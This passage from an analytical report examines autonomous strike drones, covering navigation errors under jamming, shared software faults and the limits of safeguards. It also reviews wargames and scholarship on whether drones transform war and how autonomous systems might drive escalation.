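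**Position errors.** A boundary protects people only if the drone can locate itself accurately. When satellite signals are jammed, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows as it flies. An error of 2 percent of the distance flown would reach 800 metres after 40 kilometres. A drone might then calculate that it was 800 metres from a school while flying directly above it, and so would not request the confirmation that the 500-metre rule requires. The drone can correct the estimate by comparing the ground with stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did, but snow or bomb damage may make the images useless.

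Jamming has made some weapons much less accurate than they were at first. The GMLRS, an American guided rocket, steers by satellite and inertial navigation. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites Ukrainian data, published by RUSI, in which the rocket's share of successful hits fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2023–24 and often about 8 percent in 2025. Better interception explains part of that fall, but electronic warfare also played a significant role.

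**Interactions between machines.** V2Us appear to fly in groups of six or seven, and CSIS thinks they may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though it calls this an inference. If so, an opponent could paint the same markings on its own drones and fly them among the V2Us. Operating in groups can also make a mistaken attack more likely and more destructive. Suppose each of seven drones has an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. If one drone's mistake is enough to make all seven attack, the chance of a wrong attack is nearly 7 percent. Requiring four drones to agree would reduce the chance to less than one in a million, but only if their mistakes were independent, and seven copies of the same software looking at the same bus will tend to make the same mistake.

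### One percent of 1,000 strikes

An error rate of 1 percent means an average of ten wrong strikes in every 1,000. If the errors are independent, the number will rarely exceed 16. A commander could plan for that, or decide that it is too many.

Now suppose the software works perfectly except after fresh snow, when it mistakes snow-covered farm trailers for rocket launchers. Snow falls before one operation in 20, and in that operation 200 of the 1,000 strikes hit trailers. Over 20 operations the drones still make 200 wrong strikes out of 20,000, or 1 percent, but all 200 come in a single operation, perhaps within an hour. The commander would also have learned to trust the software from the 19 operations without wrong strikes.

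A bad briefing or an outdated database can also mislead many human pilots at once. But 1,000 pilots do not usually misread the same shape in the same way, and one who notices that a supposed launcher is a trailer can warn the others.

A shared fault also undermines tests. A sample of 300 strikes without an error is reassuring only if errors are independent. If testers made all 300 checks on one sunny afternoon, they wouldn't know how the system performs in snow. If snow falls on 5 percent of days, 20 randomly chosen test days would still have a 36 percent chance of including none. For the same reason, a limit of 20 strikes per authorisation does little to contain a shared fault if 50 groups of drones launch at once. The limit helps only if someone checks the first group's results before sending the next.

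### Which safeguards work without a link

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock | Any mistake before the time runs out |
| Area limit | An accurate position | Strikes on civilians inside the area |
| Military objects only | Accurate recognition | Decoys, armoured ambulances, surrendering crews |
| Self-deactivation | A fuse that disarms reliably | Live warheads and captured software |
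| Recall | A working link | Attacks by jammed drones |
| Testing after each update | Time and varied conditions | Faults that the tests do not reveal |

A time limit is the most dependable of these because a clock needs no link, map or recognition software. An area limit is much weaker under jamming. To allow for a position error of 800 metres, a commander would have to move every boundary inwards by that distance. The corridor of 8 kilometres by 2 would shrink to 6.4 by 0.4, or 16 percent of its original area. Commanders under pressure to stop enemy tanks would be tempted to leave out the margin.

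Restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia attack as investigators describe it, since propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian by nature. It would also have ruled out attacks on the soldiers near Bakhmut. Recognising a battle tank is easier than judging what a person intends, so software has a better chance of following this limit than one that permits attacks on enemy soldiers. The restriction cannot help if the software misidentifies the object, and it would not protect people standing next to a real battle tank.

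Self-deactivation is harder for an aircraft than for a mine, which can go inert where it lies. A drone that runs out of time has to land somewhere with its warhead disarmed. If 1,000 drones deactivated and 5 percent of their fuses failed to disarm, 50 live warheads would be left on the ground. Some of the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attacks failed to explode and stayed largely intact, which let Ukrainian experts read their target lists. An enemy who recovers a deactivated drone can learn what it attacks and what it ignores, so the drone should erase or encrypt its instructions.

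Russia made recall impossible when it took the modems out of the V2U. A designer could keep a simple receiver that only listens for a coded order to stop. The receiver would not reveal the drone's position, and jamming it would leave the drone no worse off than a V2U. With this receiver, a commander could stop any drone that was not being jammed. The code would have to be hard to forge, because an enemy who could imitate it could stop the whole attack.

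Testing after each update is probably the hardest safeguard to keep up in a war. Drone software in Ukraine changes about every two weeks. If testers miss a serious fault in 2 percent of updates, the chance of fielding at least one such fault over a year's 26 updates is about 41 percent. Small Wars Journal warns that military institutions set rules for equipment before they buy it, and never planned for a weapon whose abilities could expand a week later.

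Retraining recognition software in the field would make testing it harder still. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E, which CSIS says automatically collects new images, retrains the software and sends it back to the drones. One version is for tactical units in the field. If units retrained their own software, a single fault would be less likely to affect the whole army, but a central laboratory could not test every unit's version.

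Engineers in other industries limit the damage from bad updates by releasing them in stages. If one drone in 20 received the new software first, a fault would affect about 50 of the 1,000 strikes. This works only if someone finds out what those 50 drones hit. A drone without a link sends back no pictures, and its explosion destroys any recording on board. According to Small Wars Journal, this lack of evidence could make unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Engineers also lack the results they need to correct the software. After the test near Bakhmut, piloted drones had to fly out to inspect the results. An army would have to do the same after every attack to know whether its limits were holding. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published how often its autonomous drones attack the wrong target.

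## Whether more and faster machines win, and whether they escalate

An army that doesn't know how often its autonomous drones attack the wrong target may still buy them if it expects the side with more and faster machines to win. Much of the support for that expectation comes from wargames. DARPA, the agency behind mosaic warfare, sponsored or helped to run several of them.

### The mosaic wargames

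Clark and colleagues ran three wargames set around 2035. American forces had to evacuate civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo while supporting its government, then confront a regional power attacking US allies, and finally disable a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Kenya and Tanzania.

Two American teams played each scenario, with forces of roughly equal overall strength. The Traditional team had the force the Pentagon was planning and a staff process like today's. The Mosaic team had many smaller units as well as some large ships and aircraft, and worked in three planning cells. Each cell used a simple stand-in for orchestration software, which offered three plans per turn. Clark and colleagues describe the players only as "participants".

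| Measure | Result | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to combine units in an attack | Far more for the Mosaic team | Splitting large units into small ones raises the count before play begins |
| Planning time | Shorter and steadier for the Mosaic team | Only that team had planning software |
| Simultaneous actions | More for the Mosaic team | It had more people in total |
| Losses in the third game | More units lost by the Mosaic team, at under a third of the Traditional team's cost | The model treated small units as cheap and expendable |
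| Objective in the third game | Only the Mosaic team achieved it | The enemy followed a script |

The difference in simultaneous actions narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the Traditional team left more decisions to their crewed units. A force can therefore get part of the benefit from ordinary mission command, without new machines. But as losses mounted, the Traditional players went back to planning tactics in detail, and their fifth turn took so long that they had no time for a sixth.

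Clark and colleagues also wanted to know whether commanders would trust the software. Players quickly accepted most of its plans, but Clark and colleagues admit that players tended to do so "without significant question or analysis". A player who rejected all three plans could not write another and could only change the task and run the software again. Players also focused on a single score that the software gave each plan. Given the experiments on automation bias, their quick acceptance seems more worrying than encouraging.

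A game designed around a concept can show how a staff might work with a force that does not exist yet. Players asked, for example, which communications a plan needed and how much each unit contributed, and such questions are useful to anyone building the software. But the designers assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, machine control and autonomy, so the games could not test whether such a force is possible. The assumption about communications looks optimistic, because *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

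Other games had live opponents. Benjamin Jensen and John Paschkewitz, who managed the CSBA study for DARPA, described them in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks. Students from Marine Corps University played 12 games in which an American force had to delay a brigade that outnumbered it five to one. The Americans had an ordinary Marine battalion with some aircraft in the first six games, and a half-uncrewed force of comparable combat power in the next six. With the half-uncrewed force, players sent drones ahead to find, jam and attack valuable targets, and broke up the enemy formation every time. The article gives no results for the first six games, so readers cannot tell how much the drones helped.

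Results were less encouraging in a tournament of 30 one-hour games, in which teams of two to five officers fought over a city. Having more uncrewed systems and having to manage their radio signals tended to overwhelm these small teams. Teams that could not exploit the machines fell back on ordinary tactics and suffered heavy losses fighting for buildings. The teams that did well usually included a specialist in communications or electronic warfare. Several teams also found that a decoy works only if the enemy notices it and reports it accurately, so an opponent too busy or too poorly trained to read the signals may be hard to deceive.

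RAND's *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* used mathematics instead of players. In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Suppose there are three battlefields, and Blue has six small units while Red has two large ones, each worth three small ones. Red does best by sending its large units to two different battlefields. If Blue sends four units to one battlefield chosen at random and one to each of the others, it wins two of the three battlefields two-thirds of the time, although the two sides have equal total strength.

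RAND found that small units kept their advantage even with random breakdowns, and called for more complex and realistic games. The result supports dividing a force into small units, but the game leaves out the communications and supplies those units would need.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and six RAND colleagues, 2026) considers quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus defence. It recommends that the US military use AI to exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

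The case for mass depends partly on price. Under Lanchester's square law, a side whose aircraft are one-ninth as effective as its enemy's needs three times as many to match the enemy's strength. If each costs half as much as an enemy aircraft, the larger force costs 1.5 times as much as the enemy's. RAND estimates that a crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, the larger force would cost 64 percent as much as the enemy's.

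According to ScienceBlog, the analysts expect AI to bring about this change because robotic aircraft need no trained pilots, ejection seats or life support. An air force could also store the aircraft for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles.

The saving depends on the square law. For one-way drones, it is closer to the truth that strength rises only in proportion to numbers. In that case, the side with cheap aircraft would need nine times as many as its opponent and would spend 1.9 times as much. The assumption that nobody will gain more than a ninefold advantage in quality is also weak, because it comes from a comparison of two aircraft in 1945.

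The team expects deception to keep the battlefield confusing and mission command to survive. It is more optimistic about cyber defence. At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. AI that helps programmers write better code would leave fewer flaws to find. But AI security tools can also become targets, and an enemy who took over the program guarding a network might gain access to the whole network. Cyber defence matters a great deal to a large uncrewed force, because one flaw in shared software could disable thousands of drones at once.

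### Breakthroughs and attrition in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the only one so far in which both sides have used drones by the million, and it has produced more attrition than breakthroughs. In September 2022, when drones were much scarcer, Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held lines east of Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres in under two weeks. In all of 2025, when drones were watching most of the front, Russia captured roughly 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. Minefields, trenches and a shortage of infantry also slowed advances, so drones do not explain the whole difference.

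Ukraine's monthly count of drone hits reached a record in October 2026, so Russia was still putting many targets within range of drones after months of heavy losses. If losses on this scale eventually break either army, they will probably do it by exhausting the army rather than by confusing its commanders.

The campaign in Russia's Kursk region shows how drones work with other forces. In August 2024 Ukraine jammed Russian drones and sent mechanised troops across a lightly defended border, and within two weeks it claimed to have taken about 1,000 square kilometres. Russia's Rubikon drone units later made the main supply road extremely dangerous for trucks, which cut off much of the Ukrainian force's supplies. Infantry still had to retake the towns, and Russia had recovered most of the area by March 2025.

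Counting strikes understates the importance of artillery. RAND's study of mass in Ukraine found that both armies had achieved mass mainly through artillery. Drones have since taken over most strikes, but a battery that fires for ten minutes to keep soldiers in their trenches may hit nobody and still let other troops advance. Artillery can also fire through fog that blinds a drone's camera.

Countermeasures arrive quickly, as the changes to Russia's V2U and Ukraine's drone software show. Clark and colleagues found that in the Second World War's contests over radio navigation and submarine hunting, each advance also tended to stay useful for less time than the one before. Davis calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

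This pace is a problem for RAND's idea of storing robotic aircraft for years. A country that stockpiled a million drones before a war might find that the enemy had already learned to jam their radios. Factories that can change a design in weeks may be more useful than full warehouses, though a country still needs enough drones in stock to hold out until the factories can supply updated ones.

### Whether drones have transformed war

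Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that technology in Ukraine had changed war incrementally. He pointed out that tank losses were no worse than in some battles of the world wars. He thought the success of an attack depended mainly on how deep the defences were and how well troops used cover and combined their weapons.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about air warfare. Drones are vulnerable to attack, they need costly equipment and trained operators, and ground forces can hide from them. The paper tests this theory on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and concludes that drones do not have revolutionary effects by themselves.

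The drones in those three wars were mostly larger and far more expensive than the FPV drones that now dominate in Ukraine, so the point about costly equipment has weakened. The point about operators has held up better, since an FPV strike still needs a whole crew. Hiding also still works. By 2025 Russian infantry often advanced in twos and threes and used fog to get past drones. These soldiers are hard to find, but they cannot easily gather in the numbers needed for a breakthrough. Biddle is right that armies adapt, but adapting has changed what they can do.

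Drones can have a strategic effect by preventing an enemy from winning, even if soldiers still have to hold the ground. They have helped Ukraine defend a long front with too few infantry, and its uncrewed boats helped drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. The sceptic Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, therefore goes too far in arguing that drones have been strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take or hold ground.

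The Modern War Institute compares the enthusiasm for drones with past excitement about gunpowder, machine guns and tanks, none of which made earlier forms of military power obsolete. But all three greatly changed how armies fought. Much of this dispute is about whether a new weapon must make older ones useless to count as revolutionary, or only force armies to reorganise around it. *The drone revolution?* adds that most research on drones' effectiveness studies American interventions, a narrow set of cases that offers few lessons for other wars.

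On the other side, an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes the use of drones in Ukraine as "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". Davis explains this as a "mass effect" that challenges the old principle of concentrating forces, because an army can now concentrate explosives on one place without gathering its soldiers there. Davis expects drone use to keep growing because of Jevons's paradox, which holds that people tend to use more of something as it becomes more efficient.

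Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. Their argument is stronger for a country that can outproduce its opponent in drones, but the United States still makes far fewer than Russia.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that drones have changed how far apart soldiers must stand, how supplies reach them and which weapons hit most targets, but have not removed the need for infantry or made victory quick. The war in Ukraine tests mass more than mosaic warfare. Most drones there still have a pilot each, so the war provides little evidence of what would happen if software combined them faster than an enemy could follow.

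### The "thinking machines" wargame

A force designed to confuse an opponent may also provoke it into attacking. Clark and colleagues warn that foreign leaders might see a complex and uncertain American deployment as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first. Partly for this reason, they propose keeping familiar large units alongside small ones in peacetime.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) tested how such misunderstandings might develop. Its wargame gave China, the United States, Japan and South Korea large numbers of autonomous systems. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, based in Japan, describes the main moves:

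1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, a US cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
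4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the two fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory.

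The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND's analysts looked at whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were physically present. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and put machines in danger. The analysts considered this less escalatory, because people can hold back and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate. China relied on AI for many decisions but still had crews aboard important vessels. Its opponents struggled to understand its moves, and their counterattack killed people. However, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

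Human decisions did not prevent bloodshed, though. The Japanese and American players, who relied more on human judgement, chose to sink the crewed submarine. Until then China had destroyed only machines, perhaps expecting little risk, but each attack gave its opponents more reason to respond.

Players also used autonomy settings as signals. Putting a ship's defences on automatic can show resolve, much as moving troops to a border does, because it makes a violent response harder to prevent. An opponent can see troops but may not be able to see a software setting. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Software might classify a ship that slows down to avoid a fight as an easier target.

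RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes point more clearly to misunderstanding than to speed. This was also a single game, with no comparison game in which people made all the decisions, so it can show a possible path to war but not how likely that path is.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

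Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and former US Air Force intelligence officer, used wargames as experiments. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that in 2017 he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had to propose responses after an enemy shot down an American aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that the four people aboard had died.

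In a wargame, teams that lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) also checked these findings with a survey experiment. Seven teams is a very small sample, but random assignment makes the comparison more convincing than one between unrelated crises.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The World (2022) also credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, though Trump may have had other reasons for holding back.

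Lin-Greenberg's result and RAND's are compatible, because losing a drone can provoke less anger than losing a crew even if a long series of drone losses could still lead to war. Lin-Greenberg had people decide how to respond to one incident and varied only whether a crew had died. RAND's players went through a series of incidents in which machines also made or shaped decisions.

Drones may also make such incidents more common. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the side that sends them. Opponents may also be more willing to shoot at them. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to serious retaliation half the time, and the loss of a drone one time in ten. If a rival shoots down ten drones instead of one crewed aircraft, and each incident is independent, the chance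 of at least one serious retaliation is 65 percent rather than 50. With five drones it is 41 percent, so whether drones raise the overall risk depends on how many more incidents they cause.

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, though Russia denied targeting Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland requested consultations with its allies, but nobody attacked Russia in response. Sending 20 crewed bombers would have been far more dangerous for both sides, so Russia probably would not have done it.

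### Escalation at machine speed

CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) treats the question of how people can keep control of warfare at machine speed as more fundamental than the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre compares the danger of losing control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades, but nobody has that authority over two hostile armies.

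Whether fighting escalates depends on how each side's software responds to losses, and faster machines leave leaders less time to change that response. Suppose that each side's software responds to every loss by destroying 1.5 times as many enemy machines. After ten rounds, the loss of one drone has grown into an attack on about 58. Leaders have ten days to intervene if each round takes a day, but 20 minutes if each takes two minutes. If the software instead destroys an average of 0.8 enemy machines for each one lost, the exchange dies out at either speed.

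If commanders set such rules before launch, as Petraeus and Flanagan propose, and the two governments agree on a ceasefire an hour later, the commanders may be unable to recall drones that have lost contact. Those drones could keep attacking until their time limit expires, and the enemy might think the ceasefire was a trick.

Greater AI capability does not automatically make leaders more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised crisis simulations from early 2023 in which the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy, and players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The simulations examined how people respond when they are unsure how much AI capability a rival has, so they do not show what happens when two automated forces fire on each other.

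In a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, expert players looked for ways to prevent accidents between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused or broke them. The response rules in the earlier example suggest why this could work. If one side destroys half as many machines as it loses and the other destroys 1.5 times as many as it loses, the exchange shrinks by a quarter with each pair of responses. If the first side instead destroys as many as it loses, the exchange grows by half. One side can therefore stop the escalation alone, but only by accepting more losses than it inflicts, at least for a while.
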